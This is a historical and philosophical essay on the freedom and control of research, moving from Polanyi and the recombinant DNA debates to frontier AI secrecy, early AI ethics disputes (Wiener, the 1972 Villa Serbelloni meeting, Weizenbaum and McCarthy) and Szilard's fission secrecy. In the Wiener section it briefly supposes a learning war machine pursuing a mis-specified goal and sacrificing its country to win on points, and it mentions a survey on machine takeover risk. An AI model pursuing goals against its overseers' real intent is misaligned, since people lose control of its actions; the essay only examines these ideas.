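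According to Polanyi, scientists judge their peers' work by its plausibility, its originality and its scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance for wider theory and the interest of the subject itself. The criteria of plausibility and value favor work that fits accepted ideas, while the criterion of originality favors work that overturns them. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that, if correct, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of fission. Other physicists could not find the mistake, but they did not believe the result and ignored it, and Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by doing so.

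No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but Polanyi argued that scientists can also judge the fields next to their own. An astronomer can judge some physics, a physicist some chemistry and a chemist some medicine. These overlapping judgments keep standards roughly equal across fields as distant as astronomy and medicine, so funders can compare them and move money to wherever scientists are doing the best work. Polanyi did not mind whether the money was public or private, as long as the people distributing it followed scientific opinion.

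A central planner cannot choose the next step in research well without seeing every opening that thousands of specialists see in their own areas. The planner also cannot rank the results, because only the whole network of scientists has the competence to do so. Polanyi admitted that peers sometimes suppress good unorthodox work, but he thought that cranks and political appointees would do more damage if peers did not judge research.

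Polanyi's best evidence is a British attempt at very mild planning. In the summer of 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed government money to universities, asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped to compile the chemists' list and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Royal Society sent the reports to the universities and recommended seven new schools of research, with almost no effect. Nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was professor of physical chemistry, told him about the proposed school of analytical chemistry. The episode suggests that eminent scientists find it hard to name gaps worth filling. But the Royal Society could only give advice, so its failure is poor evidence about planners who control a budget.

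Polanyi's most striking example is weaker support for his claim that nobody can predict the applications of research. On a BBC program in January 1945, someone asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. Seven months later the United States dropped the atomic bomb, whose energy comes from lost mass, as relativity predicts. Einstein could not have foreseen this when he began, but by January 1945 hundreds of physicists were building the bomb, and others had used his equation six years earlier to calculate the energy of fission. Russell and Polanyi probably missed the answer in part because governments had made the subject secret. The story better supports Polanyi's claim that scientists need to see one another's results.

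Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, finds a gap in Polanyi's jigsaw argument. If the shapes of the pieces guide the helpers well enough, the helpers do not need a supervisor, but a supervisor would not necessarily do harm. To conclude that one would, Polanyi compared science to a living organism, which outside interference can easily destroy. Fehér also cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who found that military and commercial problems had helped the development of even Newton's theory of gravitation. Polanyi was attacking deliberate direction by the state, so he could reply that no government planned Newton's work. But he would then have to accept that practical demands from outside sometimes help pure science.

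Polanyi also needed a sharp distinction between pure and applied research. As Fehér explains, Polanyi thought society could direct applied research without harm, and in 1962 he expressly set aside the vast amount of work in industrial and government laboratories. Kitcher's example of the cloning researchers shows how hard that distinction is to make.

Even for pure research, Polanyi's argument explains only why planners cannot steer scientists toward the discoveries they have chosen. Planners may still be able to prevent a discovery. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," Polanyi wrote, "you cannot shape it." He conceded that people might come to abhor a branch of science and stop it, as the Soviet government had stopped genetics for twenty-five years. He thought such interference destructive, but in the 1970s some biologists began to ask whether some discoveries should be prevented.

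### Forbidden knowledge

The idea that there are things people should not know is much older than modern science. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1972), in *The Freedoms and the Control of Science*, connected it with the myth of Prometheus, whom the gods put on trial for stealing fire. He thought no reader would seriously propose deliberately reducing knowledge, because that would require controlling thought and speech. He also defended apparently useless research on practical grounds. Without Hermann Muller's obscure experiments on fruit flies, he wrote, nobody would have thought to ask about the genetic dangers of radiation. A government that stops research for fear of unknown hazards may therefore stop the work that would have revealed them.

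Human authorities have to decide whether to forbid research before anyone knows what the researchers will find, whereas Prometheus's judges knew what fire could do. In practice, then, the authorities forbid an activity based on a guess about its results.

Sinsheimer (1976), in *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, suggested that a few such guesses might be good enough. He distinguished limits on the means of inquiry from limits on its ends. A limit on means rules out one way of finding something out, whatever the answer may be. Scientists already accepted limits on experiments that used people merely as tools, and many accepted the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which had exposed others to a danger they had not chosen. Sinsheimer put recombinant DNA research in the same group, and also worried that an escaped organism could reproduce, so nobody could undo the mistake.

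A limit on the ends of research rules out the question itself, because of what people are likely to do with the answer. Cost is an intermediate case. Someone who objects to spending 100 billion dollars on landing a man on Mars doubts that the knowledge is worth the price, but doesn't have to think the knowledge is harmful.

Sinsheimer gave four examples of research that he thought would do more harm than good in the society of his time:

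- Attempts to contact intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe. Humans might lose their self-respect if they met a far superior species, and scientists might despair on learning that someone already knew the answers.
- Simpler and cheaper ways of separating isotopes. They would make power slightly cheaper and nuclear bombs much easier to produce.
- A simple way to choose a child's sex. Farmers could use it for their animals, but parents might upset the balance between the sexes.
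- Indiscriminate research on aging. He favored relieving the infirmities of old age, but doubted that keeping everyone as young as possible for as long as possible was a desirable goal.

Some of these examples are much stronger than others. The danger of easier isotope separation follows from well-understood facts about how to make a bomb, while the effect of meeting a superior species is a guess about how people would feel. Sex selection is the most instructive example because something close to what Sinsheimer feared did happen. From the 1980s, many parents in China, India and some other countries used prenatal tests and abortion to avoid having daughters, and the proportion of boys among newborns rose sharply. But they relied largely on ultrasound, which doctors had developed to monitor pregnancies, so a ban on research into choosing a child's sex would have left ultrasound available.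 Anyone who wants to forbid a line of research therefore has to show that its results would do harm, and also that people could not do the same harm with the results of more innocent research.

Sinsheimer wanted researchers to think about the order in which they discover things, so that their ability to predict a problem would roughly keep pace with their ability to address it. For instance, he doubted the use of predicting the later effects of a genetic defect that no doctor could treat. He was not asking for permanent prohibition.

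Sinsheimer also criticized his own argument. He wrote that history from the Inquisition to Lysenko suggested that people with the power to restrain inquiry would probably abuse it, and that it might be wisest to trust no one with it. But he also doubted the usual alternative of leaving science free and controlling its applications. He thought a free-enterprise society quickly adopts almost anything profitable, enjoyable or useful for defense, and he doubted that science would thrive in a society with enough control to prevent this. That leaves scientists to restrain themselves, and Sinsheimer offered no way to ensure that they would.

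### Pace, direction and action

In *Limiting science*, the molecular biologist David Baltimore (1978), who had won a Nobel Prize in 1975, acknowledged that biologists in his field had worked with almost complete freedom. Critics wanted to push them toward subjects such as fertility and away from genetics or aging. He argued that society must set the pace of basic research but should not prescribe its directions, because basic research is effective only if scientists choose the directions themselves.

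This position fits Polanyi's mechanism well. A smaller budget leaves fewer helpers working on the puzzle, but they can still see where the next piece goes. The rule is much harder to apply when society wants to slow a single field. A cut in funding for aging research changes the pace of that field, but it also changes the direction of biology as a whole. If only society-wide changes of pace are acceptable, a public that worries about one small field must slow all the others with it, which seems a large sacrifice for the sake of respecting scientists' choices.

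Baltimore's rule can allow limits on how research is done. He had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. A biologist who waits for a safer laboratory can still study the same question.

In 1976 the philosopher Hans Jonas gave a more general reason for limiting the methods of research. He argued that the traditional freedom of inquiry rests on a distinction between thought and action. People may think what they like because thinking alone does not affect anyone else. But modern scientists learn by acting on the world. Testing a full-sized nuclear bomb, for example, means exploding one, even if the purpose is to learn something. Jonas concluded that experiments are subject to the same moral and legal limits as other actions.

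Jonas's point denies scientists a special privilege to endanger others, since curiosity is no better an excuse than profit for exposing the neighbors to a dangerous organism. It would not justify general supervision of laboratories, because most experiments endanger nobody, nor would it justify forbidding a question that a scientist can answer with pencil and paper.

### What Mill's argument protects

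Defenders of free research often draw on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that an opinion most people reject may be true, or may contain part of the truth, and that even true beliefs harden into prejudices or lose their meaning when nobody challenges them. Kitcher argues that Mill thought these benefits so important because he was generalizing from long disputes over religious freedom, and had in mind the opinions by which people decide what is worth doing with their lives. In Kitcher's reading, free discussion matters because it helps people pursue their own good in their own way. Few people's life plans depend on the structure of a particular molecule, so Mill's argument does not directly support a freedom to investigate everything.

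Free inquiry can conflict with the deeper freedom it is meant to serve, people's freedom to plan lives they see as worthwhile. Research that revives a belief in one group's inferiority makes this harder for members of that group. Kitcher therefore uses Mill's own principle against research on race and intelligence, since such research would reduce the freedom of people who already have less of it than others. He compares the research with racial abuse, which drives its targets out of a discussion instead of inviting them to reply.

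One objection to giving up research is that any exception would weaken the valuable general practice of free inquiry. Kitcher replies that people can generally keep their promises and still break one when keeping it would clearly do more harm than good. Scientists could likewise give up research only in clear cases and continue it whenever there is doubt. Some say that scientists have a duty to seek the truth, but he answers that the duty to protect people who are already badly off is far less controversial. Others claim a right to inquire whatever the consequences, but Kitcher holds that society must fairly distribute the burdens of respecting rights. He concludes that there is no right to free inquiry where it would unfairly add to the burdens of the disadvantaged.

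Kitcher's comparison with promises may be too optimistic, because it assumes that scientists can recognize the clear cases. Yet he himself expects those attracted to this research to find reasons for thinking that their own methods have overcome past errors, so he does not believe that private conscience will solve the problem.

Even so, he opposes a legal ban because he expects it to look like a cover-up, and he thinks withdrawing public funds would probably backfire in the same way. But this objection depends on the kind of harm. Research on race does harm through what people come to believe, and a ban can strengthen those beliefs. A ban on research into cheap isotope separation might be unwise or impossible to enforce, but it would not make bombs easier to build.

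### The defenses applied to AI

Polanyi's mechanism still describes a large part of AI research. University groups and some company researchers publish papers and code, and others build on them within weeks. The transformer spread through the field this way after 2017. An official picking the best design for language models in 2016 would probably have backed something else. For open research, the case against central direction is about as strong as it was for chemistry in 1962.

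Polanyi's argument against public direction of research is much weaker for frontier models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training. Researchers cannot adjust their work to results they cannot see, and several companies may solve the same problem separately. Inside each company, managers decide which large training runs go ahead. If Polanyi was right about central direction, his objections apply to those managers as well as to any public authority. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, similarly argues that Polanyi's warnings about totalitarian states also bear on capitalist democracies, where profit can replace the search for truth.

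The companies could answer that they have made rapid progress under managers and in private, which Polanyi would not have expected of pure science. But they started from decades of published work, and they still study one another's products and hire one another's staff, so some mutual adjustment continues. This is largely adjustment among competing firms, and defending competition does not rule out safety rules, since companies still compete to sell food and medicines that governments inspect and license.

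Secrecy also removes the protection of peer criticism. Outsiders can test a released model and compare its scores with those of its rivals, but they cannot check how the company made it or what its researchers learned in the process. Lederberg wrote that scientists who advise governments are no longer doing science when they go beyond their expertise and keep their advice from colleagues who might criticize it, and that they then deserve as much skepticism as any politician. He also denied special immunity to scientists who act as entrepreneurs. By the same reasoning, a company has a weak claim to scientific freedom for work it hides from other scientists.

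Publishing everything would not fully restore that claim. Peers who follow Polanyi's standards judge whether work is plausible, valuable and original, but not whether it is dangerous, so a paper on making models better at designing pathogens could meet all three standards.

Jonas's argument applies most clearly when a company releases a model. The company is selling a product, but it also learns from the release how people use the model and where it fails. Many of the people affected never agreed to take part in an experiment. Safety conditions on the release are limits on means, in Sinsheimer's sense, so one can defend them without calling any knowledge forbidden. Training a model that stays inside the company is closer to an ordinary laboratory experiment, although it can still endanger outsiders if someone steals the model or if staff let it act on other computer systems. A researcher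 who proves a theorem about machine learning on paper still has the full immunity given to thought.

Baltimore's rule is of very little use to frontier AI companies, because he was defending a pact between scientists and a public that supported their basic research. A professor with a public grant can still appeal to that pact, but most frontier researchers cannot, because private investors pay for their work.

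On Kitcher's reading, Mill's argument most strongly protects research into what AI systems do to people, because citizens cannot decide sensibly how to live with these systems unless researchers are free to study them and to publish findings that embarrass companies or governments. It gives far less protection to building a more capable model. But Kitcher's case for restraint does not automatically apply to AI, because he was considering research from which a disadvantaged group could expect no benefit, and poor people might gain a great deal from cheap medical advice or teaching. A critic of AI research would have to weigh such gains against the losses, for example if models manipulate people or take away the work they have built their lives around. If the losses proved greater, Kitcher's particular objection to a ban would mostly not apply, since models can do this kind of damage whatever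 the public believes about the research.

Sinsheimer's warning about the abuse of power applies to secret and commercial research as much as to any other. Officials who can approve or stop AI research could use that power to protect a favored company or suppress an unwelcome result. Some forms of control make this easier than others. The Soviet officials who backed Lysenko decided which theory of heredity biologists had to accept. An official who decides what researchers may ask about AI models, or which answers they may publish, comes much closer to doing the same than an inspector who checks whether a company has secured a dangerous model, because the inspector does not have to rule on any theory.

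## How AI researchers first argued about it, 1947 to 1976

Fifteen years before Polanyi published *The Republic of Science*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener told a missile engineer that he would not share his work. Wiener was then founding cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines and one of the fields that AI grew out of. The AI researchers who came after him argued about responsibility and control while physicists and biologists were still doing so, and a few people took part in more than one of these disputes.

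### Wiener's refusal

During the Second World War Wiener developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017). After the war a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused in a letter that the Atlantic Monthly published as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener 1947). He accepted that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that doing so was not always innocent. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would do nothing to protect Americans.

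Unlike Szilard, who had wanted to keep results from Germany, Wiener was keeping his from his own country's military. He also opposed official secrecy, warning that if wartime limits on what scientists could tell one another continued in peacetime, scientists would become totally irresponsible and science would eventually die. He admitted that he was censoring his own ideas and that this might sound arbitrary, but he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate". He was deciding only his own responsibility, and asked other scientists only to make their own decisions if someone approached them in the same way.

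He did not expect to stop the missile, because the paper belonged to a government organization that could supply it to the company. He therefore called his protest pro forma, but was glad of the chance to raise the issue. In *Pure Science*, an article in the Trotskyist newspaper Labor Action, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honorable but of limited use, and thought that critics with lower moral standards had attacked it with better logic.

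Wiener (1948) wrote in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, that the founders of the new field were in an uncomfortable moral position. The main difficulty was that they could not suppress the field, because the work would pass to the least responsible engineers. Wiener concluded from this that researchers should explain to the public where the work was leading and keep to subjects far from war, such as physiology, whereas people usually cite their replaceability as a reason to carry on.

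### Machines that act before anyone understands them

By 1960 Wiener was worried about a danger that did not depend on militarists. In a lecture that became *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960), he attacked the popular belief that people can always step in and change a machine's course because it can do only what they have put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program that kept a record of past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces on each side. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat its programmer. Wiener said that people might understand what such a machine was doing only long after it had finished, though he did not say that it was beyond human understanding.

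To intervene in time, people need the power to stop the machine and the knowledge that they should. Wiener compared someone who lacks this knowledge to a patient with sound muscles who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He also described an automatic bottle factory, run for maximum output, that might bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Most owners would notice the surplus sooner, so Wiener's military example is more convincing. A learning machine built to fight a nuclear war would have to practice on war games, because people could not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interrupt a machine, they must be quite sure that the purpose they have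 given it is the one they really want.

He also compared the machine to a slave. Owners wanted slaves to be intelligent and completely obedient, but he thought they could not have both.

Scientists face a similar problem because science develops so slowly that each of them sees only a small part of it. Oppenheimer had concluded that, because foresight is limited, scientists could achieve little by taking responsibility for what their research led to. Wiener thought this limit was a reason for them to try harder to imagine what lay ahead, even though they would only partly succeed. He agreed that some knowledge is better than none, but denied that this justified rushing to use every new power.

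### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

In June 1972 ten men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, Italy, to discuss the threats that machine intelligence might pose. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, organized it, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it. The others were John McCarthy, Cordell Green, Peter Landin, John Alan Robinson, Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. Michie invited Balfour, the only one with no background in machine intelligence, as a "lay assessor".

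Powell reports that McCarthy, who had given AI its name, attended as an expert speaker and told the others that it was too early to speculate. This corrects the historian Margaret Boden, who had written that he refused to come for that reason.

The meeting had direct links to the older debate. Michie took many of his ideas from the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had studied under Bertrand Russell at Cambridge. Gregory thought the most important questions about intelligent machines perhaps concerned "the ethics of responsibility". When the Rockefeller Foundation asked Jacob Bronowski about the proposal, he said a conference as good as Gregory's paper would deserve support. But Michie chose readings largely from his own field. Powell points out that Michie could have added much more, including Russell's 1960 paper on the social responsibilities of scientists and Wiener's paper of the same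 year.

Michie first called the conference "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but by the time it took place the title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". The new title no longer mentioned the researchers' responsibility, so participants could discuss the effects of their research without asking what they owed to anyone. It also covered good effects. In April 1971 Michie had listed only threats, such as unemployment, damage to people's view of their own intellect, and military dangers. Green's report on the conference gave roughly equal space to benefits, including better tools for artists and a major contribution to science.

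The risks in Green's report resemble those discussed in 2026. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control of systems too complex to understand. Automatic networks might run cities without regard for human values. Political megalomaniacs might use the technology, and so might democratic governments that wanted to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens. The group also feared cut-throat international competition. It suggested remedies including state control over access to large databases, but Powell finds that it preferred technical solutions, such as research on programs that could understand other programs. The villa's director, William Olson, thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

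Michie also surveyed the participants on the first day and again on the last. He asked when machines would approach the intelligence of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years. He also asked whether human culture would wither, improve or stay as it was, and whether there was a significant risk that machines would take over. He later put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists and published a graph of the results. Michie could only collect predictions with a survey, whereas Gregory had argued that the social consequences were moral questions, which nobody could settle by measuring outcomes.

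At the end the participants signed a joint conclusion, but did not commit themselves to any action. They agreed that important social consequences were already visible, but said machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree.

### Too early to act

The simplest reason for waiting is that nobody can make good rules for a technology that does not exist yet. Later events partly support this. Researchers largely abandoned the methods of 1972, in which programmers wrote rules for manipulating symbols, and turned to neural networks, which learn from examples. Technical standards for the old programs would have been of little use for the new ones. But Powell observes that many of the predicted harms happened anyway, by means that the group had not considered. Limits on access to large databases, or the audits of computer programs that Michie recommended later in 1972,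 would have been useful with either method.

McCarthy's more ambitious reason for waiting, which he wrote in his planned speech, was that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they could in 1972, so they would be better equipped to decide later. Some physicists had hoped that the bomb would be terrible enough to end war, but it could not advise governments on how to control it. McCarthy's argument assumed that machines would give trustworthy advice before serious harm occurred. That was itself a forecast, although he said at the same meeting that it was too early to speculate.

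Neither version gives a date or an event after which it would no longer be too early. Wiener had argued that people's understanding of their machines must keep up with what the machines can do. By that standard, people who wait for the machines to exist before trying to understand them have already fallen behind. Two years after the Serbelloni meeting, biologists called for a moratorium before anyone had shown that recombinant DNA had harmed a person. The fifty years on Michie's scale ended in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

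Powell argues that the claim that it was too early was disingenuous and partly motivated by fear for funding. The British government's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field. McCarthy explains in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that the Council wanted help deciding which requests for support to grant. Lighthill submitted his report in 1972, and it came out the next year. He was especially critical of Michie's research and wanted money to go to biomedical and industrial uses instead of robots. Powell shows that Michie knew about this threat when he set the final agenda, and that benefits were added to the plans while he was defending his department.

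The timing fits, but this evidence is circumstantial, and Powell writes only that the report might have influenced Michie's priorities. The report also explains little about McCarthy. *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford* (Earnest, 1973) records that an American military agency supported his project there. Powell attributes McCarthy's caution mainly to optimism about the technology.

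Michie kept pursuing the subject after the conference. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, tried to hold further meetings in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and proposed an undergraduate course. Balfour warned him that the others showed little interest. Of everyone at the villa, Michie had the most to fear from Lighthill, yet he tried hardest to continue. Fear for funding therefore probably explains the balanced agenda better than it explains the group's inaction.

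### Tasks that computers should not do

One of the papers Michie had circulated was by Joseph Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany with his parents in 1936. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that users responded as if it understood them. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* came out in 1976. McCarthy, Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, all at Stanford, wrote critical reviews of it, which the university's AI laboratory issued together that November.

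*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) gives the clearest statement of the argument. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must leave out the parts of experience that language cannot describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan thought the first premise was harder to apply than it looks, since people sometimes want to be treated as anonymous, for example when they vote.

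McCarthy took Weizenbaum to mean that computers could not reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that he had written the opposite and saw no way to set a limit on a computer's intelligence. He argued that a computer learns about the world through experiences different from humans', so its intelligence must always remain alien to some human affairs. McCarthy offered people who are deaf and blind as a counterexample, because they develop a view of the world much like everyone else's. That is a fair reply to the claim that unusual senses make understanding impossible, but such people, unlike computers, still grow up in human families.

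Benjamin Kuipers, a young researcher at MIT, accepted in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976) that there would be an enormous cultural gulf between people and an intelligent computer. He concluded that a computer would be a poor psychiatrist or judge, but called this a technical judgment, not a moral one. If Kuipers was right, engineers could in principle remove the objection by building a better computer.

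Weizenbaum would not have accepted this, because he objected even to a machine that worked. He feared that patients in computer therapy would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he pointed out that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that an operation that destroys essential parts of someone's personality is not a cure. He thought computer therapy was premature, but saw nothing immoral in trying to develop it with the usual medical tests for benefits and side effects.

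Such tests could show whether patients got better or worse, but not whether a whole culture was coming to think less of human beings, which was the harm Weizenbaum feared most. Unfavorable trial results would therefore not refute his claim, but for the same reason he had little evidence for it. Lederberg asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused or knew quite well that they were talking to themselves, and said that so far the answers were anecdotal.

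### "Obscene" research and the power to approve it

Weizenbaum also wanted researchers to renounce some projects. He called some of them obscene, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, or using computers where people need respect, understanding and love from one another. He thought others would have side effects that nobody could reverse or entirely foresee. The essay *Eliza's world* reproduces his argument about irreversibility, which is that once people have built computers into the vital parts of an organization, they cannot remove them without crippling it. Buchanan objected that almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport would have unforeseeable side effects too.

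McCarthy asked for a definition of obscenity and how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of it. But Weizenbaum had said that his judgments had moral force only for himself, as Stephen Downes notes in a short commentary. He was asking others to consult their own consciences. McCarthy's would be a strong objection to a law, because people need to know in advance what a law forbids. Buchanan did not find the appeal to conscience reassuring, since nobody knows what another person's conscience will tell him.

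McCarthy thought the matter would not stay private. He believed the technology assessment movement, which wanted experts to study the effects of new technologies in advance, was trying to gain "power of approval" over science, and that Weizenbaum was helping it. Weizenbaum had attacked the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's work on computer therapy. McCarthy reasoned that once people regard a colleague's research as based on an obscenity, many will ask how to prevent it. He said that Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, had already made proposals, and he asked whether scientists did not have reason to fear what might happen if Senator Kennedy read Weizenbaum's book.

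Weizenbaum had written that people should discuss dangerous views, not suppress them, and that nobody needs experts or priests to settle moral questions. He accused McCarthy of being preoccupied with power, and concluded that it was no wonder they talked past each other. Weizenbaum was mostly discussing what researchers owed to others, while McCarthy was worried about who would control researchers. A person can condemn research without wanting it banned, as Kitcher later did, but McCarthy feared what other people would do with the condemnation. His fear about technology assessment proved exaggerated. Congress had set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, but never gave it the power to approve research, and closed it in 1995.

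Weizenbaum had used recombinant DNA research as an example in his book and had written of a duty to exempt life from "the madness of treating everything as an object". McCarthy's most searching question was how to apply that principle, because as far as he could tell the biologists were worried only that something infectious might escape. A secure laboratory may be enough if the danger is infection, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to treat life as an object at all. In the same year, Sinsheimer similarly distinguished limits on the means of inquiry from limits on its ends.

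The dispute over recombinant DNA was then at its height. In April 1976, the month of McCarthy's question, the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded in 1945, compared transplanting genes with splitting atoms in *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research*. Weizenbaum attacked the research again in a letter to *Science* in July. By Buchanan's account, he took the same position as in the book, where he had asked why anyone should have to explain such a reason for stopping. Buchanan replied with the best criticism in the exchange, that if scientists give no reasons for halting or continuing research, the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions about it.

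Weizenbaum did not answer him. In an email to Buchanan that September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that the review was deep enough to need a careful reply, but that he would not find the time to write one.

### Lederberg's doubt

Lederberg took part in both debates. He was a geneticist who also helped lead one of Stanford's AI projects, and in 1976 he defended Harvard's recombinant DNA research in a letter to the mayor of Cambridge. The New York Times Book Review had asked him to review Weizenbaum's book and accepted his review, but apparently never printed it.

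Lederberg discussed speech recognition in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum had written that its chief military sponsor saw it as a long step toward an automated battlefield. He also feared government eavesdropping, citing a newspaper report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using computers to sort intercepted cables and telexes. He thought that only technical limits kept the agency from doing the same with telephone calls. Lederberg agreed that the technology might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but said it might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. He noted that people still argued about whether Gutenberg, Faraday and Oppenheimer had done more harm than good, and said he did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations were dangerous.

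Both predictions came true. Computers now transcribe speech in ordinary offices, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 show that the NSA learned to turn recorded calls into searchable text. Lederberg's argument gives researchers less of an excuse than Oppenheimer's does, because Lederberg could foresee the main effects quite well and was only unsure how to weigh them. Someone in that position still has to decide whether to do the work. Lederberg left it to society's institutions to adapt, and said that it was important to warn them.

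### Programs that nobody understands

Szilard, Oppenheimer and Bridgman would have recognized the arguments about withholding results, foresight and outside control. The AI researchers added a worry about who is responsible when people make decisions with programs that neither the makers nor the users understand.

Wiener had raised this problem about machines that learn. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, which cites Wiener's paper, found the same problem in programs that did not learn. Some programs were based on explicit theories, such as Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. A user who thought Mathlab had given a wrong answer must either have found a programming error or disagree with a particular mathematical theory. But governments and armies also relied on huge programs that teams of programmers had patched until they worked, such as the systems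 that selected targets in Vietnam. Nobody could trace the results of these programs to a theory and dispute it. In his book, Weizenbaum added that managers, doctors and officials did not feel responsible for the decisions such programs produced.

Buchanan agreed that this happened, but he thought competent managers would learn a program's limits before using it and remain willing to overrule it. He also wanted programs to show the steps of their reasoning, so that a manager could reasonably accept responsibility for the result. Lederberg was less hopeful that people would understand how programs solved problems. He thought some problems were too complex for programs that people had written out in full, and that programs would have to grow beyond their original design. People might then solve problems without understanding the solutions. He advised treating each such program as an experiment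 and trusting it only after experience had shown that it worked.

All of them still wanted people to answer for the results. Lederberg (1976) wrote in his first draft, which he emailed to McCarthy, that those who deify machines deserve the human sacrifices that may follow. He later changed one sentence, probably this one, because Weizenbaum had pointed out an unintended meaning. The final version says instead that people who give up responsibility for moral decisions, to machines or to grand abstractions, could bring about another holocaust. Kuipers held that a human must be responsible for every act of a machine, at least until someone could explain what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.

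Kuipers did not say which human was responsible. The older defense of scientists was that whoever used their work was to blame. But an official who follows a program's advice without understanding it has made much less of a choice, and the programmers may not have foreseen that advice. Biology offered a partial precedent, since an organism that escaped from a laboratory could spread without anyone's decision. But people might also ask a program to choose targets or run a city and then act on its answers, which they would not do with an organism.

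## Withholding results

When Wiener refused in 1947 to send out his wartime paper, he knew that a government office could supply another copy. Withholding a result works only if everyone who has it, or will soon have it, keeps it secret. Even then, secrecy usually only delays others, because anyone who repeats the experiment should get the same answer. The length of the delay depends on how many groups could do the work and whether they would think of trying. Secrecy also does not stop people who already know the result from using it. And outsiders may notice that researchers in a field have stopped publishing and guess why.

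### Fission, 1939 to 1946

In 1939, Leo Szilard tried to persuade physicists to withhold their results. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, traces his plan to 1935, before anyone knew that uranium could split. Szilard suspected that a chain reaction was possible, in which particles released by one nucleus would break up others. He proposed that physicists working on it share their results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

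On February 2, 1939, while physicists were still unsure whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was trying to find out. He mentioned the danger of a bomb and said that a cable would follow if physicists in New York agreed on any steps toward secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission research but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

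Fermi and Szilard found the same thing at Columbia that month. Fermi had answered Szilard's first appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised support.

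Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented agreement that seemed to come from two refugees. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced the discovery, so it already seemed to be public. Szilard cabled a correction, but Joliot replied that he would publish. On April 22 *Nature* printed his group's estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Official research soon began in Britain and Germany.

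These were reasonable objections from someone who thought a bomb was many years away and would need tons of uranium. But Joliot and Fermi both believed laboratories everywhere were racing to answer the question, when only their own two groups were doing this kind of experiment. Columbia was willing to wait, so if Joliot had also kept silent, the news might have been delayed for some time.

The war stopped physicists in Britain, France and Germany from publishing after September 1939, but Americans continued. In April 1940 Szilard asked a government committee to act, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already held back his own paper on nuclear reactors. He recognized that withholding papers was a greater sacrifice for young physicists who were not yet well known, and proposed paying them for it.

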